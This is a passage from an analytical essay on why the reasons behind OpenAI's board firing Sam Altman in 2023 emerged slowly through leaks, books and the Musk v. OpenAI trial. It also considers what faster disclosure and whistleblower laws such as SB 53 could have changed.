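On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

Musk's claims failed because they missed the legal deadline, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, as he alleged. It also did not settle whether Altman had been honest with the old board. A magistrate judge had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant enough for lawyers to ask about, and Musk's side used them to attack Altman's credibility, but no claim in the case depended on whether the directors had been right to fire him.

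The jurors could have reached the same verdict whether they believed Toner and Murati or Altman. Musk had also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, but that request failed along with the rest of his case.

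## Why the later accounts found what the first coverage did not

The directors' case for firing Altman came out in parts by the end of the trial, two and a half years later. Some of it was public within three weeks, other parts took more than a year, and a few might never have appeared if Musk had not sued. The dates below are dates of first publication, with the number of days since the firing on 17 November 2023.

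| What became public | First published | Kind of source | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directors thought Altman had not been consistently candid with them | OpenAI's announcement, 17 November 2023 | Official statement | 0 |
| Some directors felt Altman had misrepresented their views to get Toner removed | The New Yorker, 1 December 2023 | Anonymous source close to the board | 14 |
| Senior executives had complained to the board about Altman | TIME, 6 December 2023 | Anonymous sources close to the board | 19 |
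| Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Axios, February 2024 | News report, confirmed by OpenAI | About 90 |
| Murati had criticised Altman to the board | The New York Times, 7 March 2024 | Anonymous sources, partly confirmed by Murati that evening | 111 |
| Altman had not told the board that he owned the fund | Toner's podcast interview, 28 May 2024 | Named former director | 193 |
| Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three GPT-4 features, when it had approved one | Hagey's excerpt, 28 March 2025 | Book based on interviews | 497 |
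| Sutskever's memo began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" | Reports of Sutskever's deposition, by 2 November 2025 | Sworn testimony | 716 at the latest |
| WilmerHale wrote no report of its review | The New Yorker, 6 April 2026 | Magazine investigation | 871 |
| Murati told Altman that weekend that the directors had explained their reasons to her | Trial exhibits, May 2026 | Text messages | About 900 |

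TIME gave the first detailed account of the charge about Toner, but Charles Duhigg had published a vaguer version in The New Yorker five days earlier. He reported that directors had compared notes and some felt Altman had misrepresented them as wanting her removed. The date given for the memo is the latest possible one. The accusation had appeared by 2 November in Chelsea_Sun's *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (2025), although with "persistent" in place of "consistent".

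Publication dates can make a fact look harder to find than it was. Sutskever's testimony became public a month after he gave it. Hagey may have known about the GPT-4 approvals long before her excerpt appeared, since an author has good reason to save new material for a book.

The general complaint about Altman was public from the first night, and later accounts mostly added the specifics. Kara Swisher posted on X that the directors who voted against Altman found him "manipulative and headstrong", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). She said this sounded like a typical Silicon Valley chief executive and that she would be eager to hear "actual specifics".

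### How much did reporters need more time?

Duhigg's article is a good test of this explanation, because he worked quickly and still got one of the most important facts. NextDraft's *An Open(AI) Marriage* noted that he was finishing an article about Microsoft and OpenAI when the board fired Altman. He had already spent six months reporting on the two companies, and then had about ten days to find out what had happened and rewrite the article. The months before the firing probably helped him more than the days after it, because he already had the kind of sources that a reporter starting from nothing that Friday would have had to find.

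Hagey had much longer than the first reporters. According to *OpenAI Saga Part 4*, she pursued all the major sources, including Altman, for over a year. That allowed her to establish the order of events, for example that the directors learned who owned the fund shortly before Sutskever called Toner. Farrow and Marantz investigated for 18 months and found, among other things, that a report many people assumed existed had never been written.

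The passage of time is a much weaker explanation for the late reporting of the GPT-4 approvals. Toner had known about them since before the firing and could have described them briefly at any time. In May 2024 she alluded to inaccurate safety information but didn't give this example. Reporters had ten more months to find it, but the only related detail to emerge was Daniel Kokotajlo's second-hand account of the test in India. Very few people knew about the example, and none of them had yet chosen to make it public.

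### Who was willing to talk

The most common reason the facts in the table came out later is that someone who already knew them decided to tell a reporter or the public. This explains the charge about Toner, the executives' complaints, Murati's role, Altman's silence about the fund, the GPT-4 approvals and probably the missing WilmerHale report.

Toner became more open about the board's reasons over time. She spoke to The Wall Street Journal three weeks after the firing, and Al-Sibai observed that she was fairly open about how the board had fired Altman but terse about why. Six months later she gave examples on a podcast. By then WilmerHale had finished its review, and OpenAI was facing criticism for the agreements that discouraged former employees from speaking against it. Either could have made it easier for her to speak, but it's not clear which mattered to her.

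The two executives who supplied the evidence, Sutskever and Murati, had more to lose. Sutskever was still at OpenAI when the review ended (Fortune, 2024), and so was Murati. He left that May and she left in September. Hagey's excerpt, which described in detail what Murati told Toner, came out six months later. The timing suggests that Murati's departure made it easier for someone to describe the conversation, but it doesn't prove that she was a source, because Toner could have described it herself.

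One side supplied most of the early information, which explains the tone of the first week's coverage better than it explains any particular gap in the table. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them "There's been an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. She was repeating what others had told the board, so her testimony is weak evidence of the exact words. It does fit what reporters saw, which was a group of people eager to discuss the board's conduct and almost nobody prepared to discuss Altman's.

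In November, Altman's supporters were almost the only people giving reporters their side, partly because the directors said so little. The supporters would have talked to reporters anyway, but the directors' silence left their account largely unanswered. By December, OpenAI had become the quieter side.

### What documents and courts added

Documents mostly confirmed what people had already leaked. Readers had known since December 2023 that Sutskever had collected about 20 examples of Altman misleading executives, so they could have guessed most of what the memo's opening words revealed about the accusation. The text messages between Murati and Altman are an exception, because until they appeared, outsiders had good reason to think that the directors had not explained themselves to anyone at the company.

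The court case helped mainly by making people who had avoided the subject answer questions about it. Sutskever had spoken only through a lawyer. Murati's only public account had been a defensive note to staff, and Futurism stressed that she was now answering under threat of perjury. Questioning by the other side's lawyers also revealed how little of his memo Sutskever had checked, which no one leaking on the directors' behalf would have volunteered.

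The depositions that Heath excerpted also contain facts that no earlier leak or book is known to have revealed. The board had considered four AI safety researchers as new directors: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed with a lawyer that Altman had dragged his feet over adding such a person, and recalled that he generally proposed people with a commercial start-up background instead. She also said Altman had wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the presidential campaign of Will Hurd, who had left the board to run, while expecting Hurd to return to the board. Altman dropped the idea after all three independent directors told him it seemed very inappropriate.

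Toner saw the proposed donation as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". The proposal was at least a striking lapse of judgement, though Altman did raise it with the directors and take their advice, as a chief executive should. These are useful additions to the story of the board seats, but they don't change the explanation for the firing that readers already had.

News reports can also leave out parts of testimony. Field and Lopatto's live coverage reported Toner testifying that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, much as she had said in 2024, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports the same. Business Insider's report made it look as if she had changed her account. The apparent change may only be a difference between reporters, or she may have mentioned both versions.

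It was partly luck that anyone testified at all, since nobody was suing over the firing itself.

### Why the directors said so little

The directors' best-known explanation for their secrecy covers only the period before the firing. Toner said they told no one except their legal team beforehand because Altman would have tried to stop them, Quartz reported. They no longer needed surprise once they had fired him on the Friday, but they still gave no examples that weekend, even when their own staff were begging for them.

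Reporters and commentators have offered several reasons for this second silence. The directors themselves have confirmed surprisingly little of it under their own names.

The most widely repeated reason for the directors' silence is that they were protecting Murati. It comes from Hagey, who writes in a passage Reece quoted that the board "felt they couldn't divulge" where some of its most detailed evidence had come from. She doesn't attribute this to a named director. The closest statement from a director is Toner's complaint, reported by Field, that Murati would not tell her team about her own part. If Toner was waiting for Murati to do this, the directors presumably thought Murati should be the one to reveal it. Several other employees had told the board that they feared retaliation, so Murati may not have been the only person the directors wanted to protect.

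But this reason can't explain everything the directors withheld. Of the six incidents McCauley later confirmed as factors in the firing, she mentioned screenshots only for the message about GPT-4 Turbo. Without exposing any executive, the directors could have told the staff that Altman had launched ChatGPT without informing the board, or that he had not disclosed his ownership of the fund. The test in India was more awkward to disclose, because an employee had tipped off McCauley about it and the disclosure would have embarrassed Microsoft, whose help the directors badly needed that weekend.

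The second reason is legal advice. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that an outside lawyer had told the directors to keep quiet. Two people familiar with the board's thinking had already told Duhigg that its members felt bound by confidentiality. Of the four directors, only Sutskever is known to have criticised the advice publicly, which he did in court. Legal advice is normally confidential, so the public may never learn exactly what the lawyers recommended.

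The directors also had grounds to fear being sued. Robison's article on Toner's December 2023 interview reports that a company lawyer warned the directors they would breach their fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in the interests of the organisation they oversee, if OpenAI fell apart. The warning was an argument for giving in, and Toner did not present it as the reason she had kept quiet. Still, directors who had just heard it, while investors were exploring legal action, were likely to choose their words carefully. Publicly calling a famous man a liar is also riskier than saying he was not consistently candid. A reasonable guess is that they used the milder phrase because of the legal risk.

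Hagey's remaining explanation is that the directors had counted on Murati to calm the staff. This explains why they thought they could say little, but not why they wanted to. It also can't explain why they still said little on Saturday and Sunday, because Murati and the other executives had demanded an explanation within hours.

Murati's text messages largely resolve thezvi's objection that protecting her was no reason to hide the directors' case from her. The directors seem to have been slow to tell her, but not to have refused. They gave no one else at the company a detailed explanation.

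After Altman's return, the departing directors had another reason to wait. They had made an independent investigation a condition of leaving, according to the summary of Farrow and Marantz's article. In Duhigg's article, a person familiar with the board's discussions already cited a "full and independent investigation" as one of the things the directors had won. The directors probably expected the investigators to make their case for them, with more authority than they had, though none of them is on record as saying so.

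OpenAI's short summary of the review gave no examples of what Altman had allegedly done. Six people close to the review told Farrow and Marantz that it seemed designed to limit transparency. Taylor was one of the two people in charge of it, and McCauley testified that she had worried about whether he could be impartial towards Altman when he joined the new board. She recalled Taylor telling D'Angelo, in an earlier interview for a board seat, that he had known Altman for a long time. But Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's independence.

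Zilis told the court that she was concerned "more than anything else" that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Musk's lawyers represented her, so she had reason to be critical of OpenAI, but she was right that it had not given the public a full account. A full written report in March 2024 could have settled much of what reporters spent two more years finding out.

### A mistake, or a weak case?

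Almost everyone who has written about the board's silence thinks it was a mistake, including people who think the firing was right. thezvi called the failure to share information in time part of a "botched execution". Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thought the board's decision was wrong but not outrageous, argued in 2024 that directors who fire a chief executive in this way owe everyone affected a clear and convincing explanation. Murati testified that the board "wasn't transparent" about the firing and hadn't followed a process people could trust.

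Murati's criticism is the most interesting of these, because she had supplied much of the evidence and had heard the directors' reasons. If those reasons did not convince her, the problem may have been more than poor communication. She may have thought the complaints were true but not serious enough to fire Altman for, which was roughly Achiam's view. Her testimony is also consistent with her having decided by Sunday that saving the company mattered more than who was right.

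A published list of examples could have failed to persuade people, because the best-known one, the release of ChatGPT, had an innocent explanation. According to *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, the launch was such a minor event that many of OpenAI's own staff missed it. Some of those who did know bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

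Toner gave the court a different reason for caring about the launch. She was not surprised to have been left out, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", and she had come to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the directors supervise him. The launch mattered to her because of everything else she had seen, which an employee reading about it on the Saturday would not have known.

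Other items would have been harder to dismiss. Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was needed. Schizer said no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he had not established these facts himself. But most people would probably agree with him about the false statement, if Altman knew it was false.

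The directors had a reasonable case, but each part of it was open to dispute, and some of the strongest parts came from people they did not want to name. Presenting it well in a weekend would have been difficult even with good advice. Their silence is poor evidence that they had nothing, because frightened people with a decent case and cautious lawyers would have behaved in much the same way. It is equally poor evidence of the terrible secret that many people inferred in November 2023, and no such secret has emerged from two and a half years of leaks, books and sworn questioning.

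### Did slow reporting succeed where fast reporting failed?

Coverage in the first five days after the firing did not give readers an example of Altman's conduct that they could judge. But by 9 December, 22 days after the firing, reporters working to ordinary deadlines had published the charge about Toner and the executives' complaints. A person who read only those articles would have had the directors' motives about right, but would have known little about safety reviews and would not have known that Murati was one of the complaining executives.

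The later accounts did better largely because they came after people had left OpenAI, finished with the review or received a subpoena. Taking longer to report mattered less than this access. Even a very patient reporter in January 2024 would have faced most of the same obstacles as a hurried one.

In their books, Hagey and Hao put the events in order and explained who had told what to whom, which neither the leaks nor the court case did. People who leak usually want to make a particular point that week. The first report of Sutskever's anger over a promotion, for example, made him look petty because it appeared on its own. Lawyers ask about whatever helps their client, and neither side in *Musk v. Altman* needed a balanced history of the board. Hagey and Hao had room for Toner's early proposal of reforms short of dismissal, the directors' suspicion that Sutskever might be a spy, and the staff's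 second thoughts in 2024. Hagey could also include Altman's replies to many of the accusations.

The books may have helped the lawyers too. Five of the six incidents that a lawyer read out to McCauley had appeared in Hagey's excerpt. The exception was the delay in appointing a safety expert. The lawyers had Sutskever's memo and other documents, so they may not have taken the list from her. If they did, McCauley's answers confirm Hagey's reporting more than they add to it. Lawyers did use the excerpt to question Sutskever about his state of mind. They could hardly have done that with a report that some directors found Altman "manipulative and headstrong".

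## What the delay means for warnings that must be acted on quickly

OpenAI announced Altman's return less than five days after the board fired him. Hagey's excerpt, the fullest account of the reasons before the deposition and the trial, came out 497 days after the firing. The December 2023 reports were quick by ordinary standards, but they still came more than a week too late to affect the outcome.

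Anyone hoping to change employees' minds with evidence had even less time, roughly two days from noon on Friday. On Sunday night Altman and Murati were already discussing when to send the employees' letter, and by the end of Monday 97 per cent of the staff had signed it.

The directors already had the evidence when those two days began. Sutskever had sent his memo weeks earlier, Toner knew about the GPT-4 approvals, and the directors had their own emails about the startup fund. The hard part was releasing some of this and getting people who were angry with them to believe it.

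### Would the evidence have changed anything?

After reading Hagey's excerpt, Casey Newton asked his Platformer readers to imagine that the board had told everyone what it knew when it announced the firing. "And what would it have changed?" he wrote, in a passage that the German blog post *Warum wurde Sam Altman 2024 gefeuert?* reprints. Newton thought the directors had failed as stewards of OpenAI whatever their reasons. He was generous in listing what they might have said, because he included the executives' complaints and screenshots, which the directors did not feel free to use.

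The employees' letter is the best evidence that an explanation would have helped. The signatories complained about the lack of evidence and claimed that senior leaders had tried to accommodate the board's concerns, PYMNTS reported. Most signatories did not know that one of those leaders had supplied much of the evidence. Murati's name came first on the letter and Sutskever's soon after it, according to Fortune (2024). An employee deciding whether to sign must have thought that two of the best-informed people at the company considered the accusation baseless. Had the employee known about the memo, the same names would have suggested that Altman's accusers were now frightened for the company.

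Some former employees later turned against Altman over his honesty. Todor Markov, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, called him "a person of low integrity" in a declaration quoted by Fortune (2025). Markov accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements for departing staff. Altman has said he did not know about the provision that put their equity at risk. Markov works for a rival, but his declaration shows that at least one insider cared about evidence about Altman's honesty once there was a document to argue about.

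The first counterargument is that an employee who believed every word of the memo could still have lost a lot of money if Altman stayed away. The staff's share sale was due to close at the beginning of December, and nobody had yet wired the payments. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive Capital, the investment firm leading the deal, was pressing ahead on the assumption that he could be lured back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

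DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* later relayed anonymous interviews from Business Insider. One person said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity" were at stake. A former employee called the employees' threat to leave "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked".

If the employees' threat to quit was partly a bluff, the directors were less reckless than they looked on the Monday, when The Irish Times reported that they were prepared to test employees' willingness to leave. But people who signed the letter to protect their shares would not have changed their minds on learning that Altman had misled a director. Fortune also reported that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter, which would mean it was not entirely the staff's own work, but the reporter wrote only "I understand" and did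 not name the firm or a source.

Rosie Campbell's explanation is more useful than the anonymous ones because she gave it under oath. Campbell worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, and the directors might have hoped for support from employees like her. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report on the trial, says she signed the staff letter only because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She saw Altman's return as "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate".

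Campbell feared that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. Evidence about his honesty would not have eased that fear, and the directors had no convincing plan for running the company without him. She was testifying for Musk after leaving OpenAI, which had dissolved her team, and she may remember herself as more reluctant than she was. But she also told the jury that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, which his lawyers would not have wanted her to say.

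Sutskever's and Murati's actions give a stronger reason to doubt that evidence would have changed the outcome. Sutskever wrote the memo, Murati supplied most of its screenshots, and both signed the letter. Each has said they backed Altman's return because they feared OpenAI would fall apart. If that fear led the memo's own author to back Altman, it could also have led people who had only just read the memo to back him.

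Employees signed the letter on the Monday, however, when the company's collapse was a real possibility. On the Friday there was no letter and no offer from Microsoft. Threatening to leave is much safer alongside 700 colleagues than alongside 50, so a few dozen early doubters might have slowed the campaign. They would still have needed many others to join them, because even if a third of the staff had refused to sign, the letter would have had about 500 signatures, as many as when it first made the news.

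Investors had even less reason than employees to be swayed, because their shares would have been worth little if the staff left. By spring 2025, when reports about the startup fund and the alleged lie to remove Toner were public, investors had agreed to put another $40 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion, a figure that *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* mentions alongside its summary of Hagey's excerpt. This is imperfect evidence that they would not have been swayed in 2023, because Altman was by then secure in his job and the company was far bigger.

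Microsoft could have checked part of the directors' case itself, because its own people sat on the DSB. Its main aim was to keep its access to OpenAI's technology, and Nadella said on the Monday after the firing that Altman would be working with Microsoft "irrespective of where Sam is". If the directors had asked Nadella on the Friday which GPT-4 features the DSB had approved, he might have been slower to offer Altman a job. The call would have been awkward, because they would also have had to raise Microsoft's unapproved test in India.

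A good explanation on the Friday would probably have slowed the letter and given the directors more leverage when they negotiated the terms of Altman's return. They might, for example, have insisted that the investigators publish a written report. The explanation probably would not have prevented his return, because so many people signed out of fear for the company or their shares. By Monday, even excellent evidence would have made little difference.

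### What a fast disclosure would have needed

The directors could not responsibly have published Sutskever's 52-page memo. He had not checked much of it, and Altman's allies could have used one false claim, perhaps about Y Combinator or Brockman's time at Stripe, to discredit the rest. An account of three or four verified incidents would have been fairer to the people named and harder to dismiss.

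Altman's message about GPT-4 Turbo was the directors' best document, and Kwon could have confirmed or denied its claim about the legal department. But Altman had sent it to Murati, so publishing it would have identified her. The GPT-4 approvals and the startup fund were safer to publish because the directors had learned about both themselves. It was only fair to give Altman a chance to answer, but asking him in advance would have warned him. The directors could have put the incidents to him on the Friday call and published his answers with their own statement, though he would have had only a few minutes to respond to something that could end his career.

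Even simple incidents are easy to get wrong. According to Business Insider, McCauley testified that Altman wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo "before its launch in India". Other accounts treat the clearance claim and the India release as separate incidents, and the model tested in India was an early version of GPT-4. Either McCauley or the reporter seems to have combined the two, two and a half years later and with lawyers present. If the board had made the same mistake in a statement, OpenAI's executives could have truthfully denied part of it.

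The disclosure also needed a witness willing to be named, and on the Friday the directors had one in Sutskever, to whom Altman had allegedly misreported McCauley's words. He could have described that conversation when he faced the staff that day and they asked whether the firing was a coup, and McCauley could have confirmed her part of it. Neither account would have exposed Murati. By Monday morning Sutskever had changed sides, and the directors had lost their only first-hand witness to the most serious charge.

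A warning can attract attention very quickly when someone puts their name to it. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and posted a letter on X that drew more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators together behind one bill. That week, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that one House Democrat wanted Congress to "act with urgency".

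Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described Coxon's warning as being about AI escaping human control. Readers did not have to decide who was telling the truth about a private conversation. If a named person had accused Altman, another named person would have denied it within hours, and many employees would have believed the denial. A named accusation is still fairer than an anonymous leak, because the accused knows whom to answer and readers can consider the accuser's motives.

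Legal clearance takes time, but the directors had been talking to lawyers for weeks before the vote and could have used that time to agree on a page of facts that each of them was prepared to defend. Under American law, public figures rarely win libel cases over statements that the speaker honestly believed. The directors' duty of confidentiality was probably the harder obstacle, and a lawyer would have had to decide which facts they could share with the staff and which with the public. Lawyers can also cut so much from a statement that nothing useful is left. The phrase "not consistently candid" accurately summarized the directors' view but gave employees almost no information.

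Finally, someone other than the directors needed to have seen the evidence, because the staff had little reason to take the board's word that weekend. A reporter who had read the documents beforehand could have helped, and Duhigg was already six months into an article about OpenAI and Microsoft. But a responsible reporter would have called Altman for comment before publishing, which would have ended the secrecy. So the directors would have had to hand over the documents when they fired him, and checking them might have taken most of the weekend.

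A law firm hired in October would have been safer. Its lawyers could have read the screenshots, questioned Murati in confidence and stated in writing what they had seen without naming her. They would have heard only one side, and would have had to say so. Reviews that began after the firing were bound to be too slow. Shear's 30-day deadline for hiring an investigator fell about four weeks after Altman's return was agreed, and WilmerHale's review took three months.

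All of this required telling more people, and the directors' greatest fear was that Altman would find out. Telling one more law firm would have added little to that risk, but interviewing Kwon, Lightcap and the other people in the memo would have made him much more likely to hear of it.

### How far one case can be stretched

The directors acted quite quickly on the original warning. Murati and Sutskever brought them their concerns in the autumn, and by mid-November the board had used its legal power to fire Altman. Many people who discover something dangerous at work have no board with that power to go to, or have one that ignores them. OpenAI's story is therefore more useful for understanding how such a decision gets reversed than how to get one made.

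The delay is also a poor guide to how journalists handle a warning they receive in advance, because they heard about this one only after the firing. If a newspaper had received Murati's screenshots in October, it might have published in a week or spent three months on the story.

How quickly a warning can be checked also depends on its subject. Whether Altman misled the directors depends on private conversations and on what he knew at the time. If an employee warns that a model can help somebody build a weapon, outside experts can test the model and may reach an answer in days. Such a warning might also leave much less than five days to act. Nobody has shown that the long wait for the reasons behind Altman's firing led to an accident.

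### The channels that exist in 2026

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives employees some protection that Murati and her colleagues did not have. It protects staff who deal with serious safety incidents when they report a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and bars them from making materially false statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

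The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it well below that, so the law probably would not have applied to the GPT-4 incidents even if it had existed at the time. The table below assumes a newer model and an employee who reports the same conduct today. Its answers are based on a reading of the statute, and no court has ruled on facts like these.

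| Complaint from 2023 | Would SB 53 protect an employee who reported it? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft tested a model in India without the DSB's approval | Probably, if OpenAI's published framework required that approval |
| Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three GPT-4 features | Unclear, because he said it privately to directors |
| Altman misreported the legal department's view on GPT-4 Turbo | Probably, if the model then skipped a review that the framework required |
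| Altman did not disclose that he owned the startup fund | No, though older California law protects reports of suspected lawbreaking |
| Altman misreported McCauley's view of Toner | No |
| Altman undermined executives and caused chaos | No |

SB 53 would have helped most inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. According to the text on FindLaw, they do not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused in it. In principle, then, a complaint about Altman could have reached the independent directors without reaching him. But the crisis lasted only about five days, much less than a quarter, and anonymity would have done little to protect Murati because so few people knew what Altman had told her. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies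 can probably work out who made many of these reports.

LawAI also notes that the law does not cover contractors or board members, so it would not have helped Toner, McCauley or D'Angelo, who were on the board. Nor does it explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so employees still could not have read them that weekend. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, although a whistleblower can also sue. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the protections are not good enough as written, but that the state could improve them by interpreting the law generously.

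Outside evaluators now work inside some laboratories too. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces OpenAI's agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. The organisations can publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Such evaluators might have noticed the test in India or an unapproved GPT-4 feature if their agreed work had included reviewing deployments. But they would have had no reason to know who owned the startup fund or what Altman had told Sutskever about McCauley.

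Events at OpenAI in October 2026 suggest that using outside channels can still be risky. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) recounts that the company had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three denied mishandling sensitive information and told OpenAI's safety committees in an open letter that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found clear violations of its policies and denied that the firings were about raising safety concerns.

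Wang, Korbak and Balesni answered under their own names a week after the first news report, while Toner took six months to give her examples. Readers still could not tell from the two statements who was right. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. SB 53 requires them to report the most serious incidents to the state, but the state does not have to share those reports.
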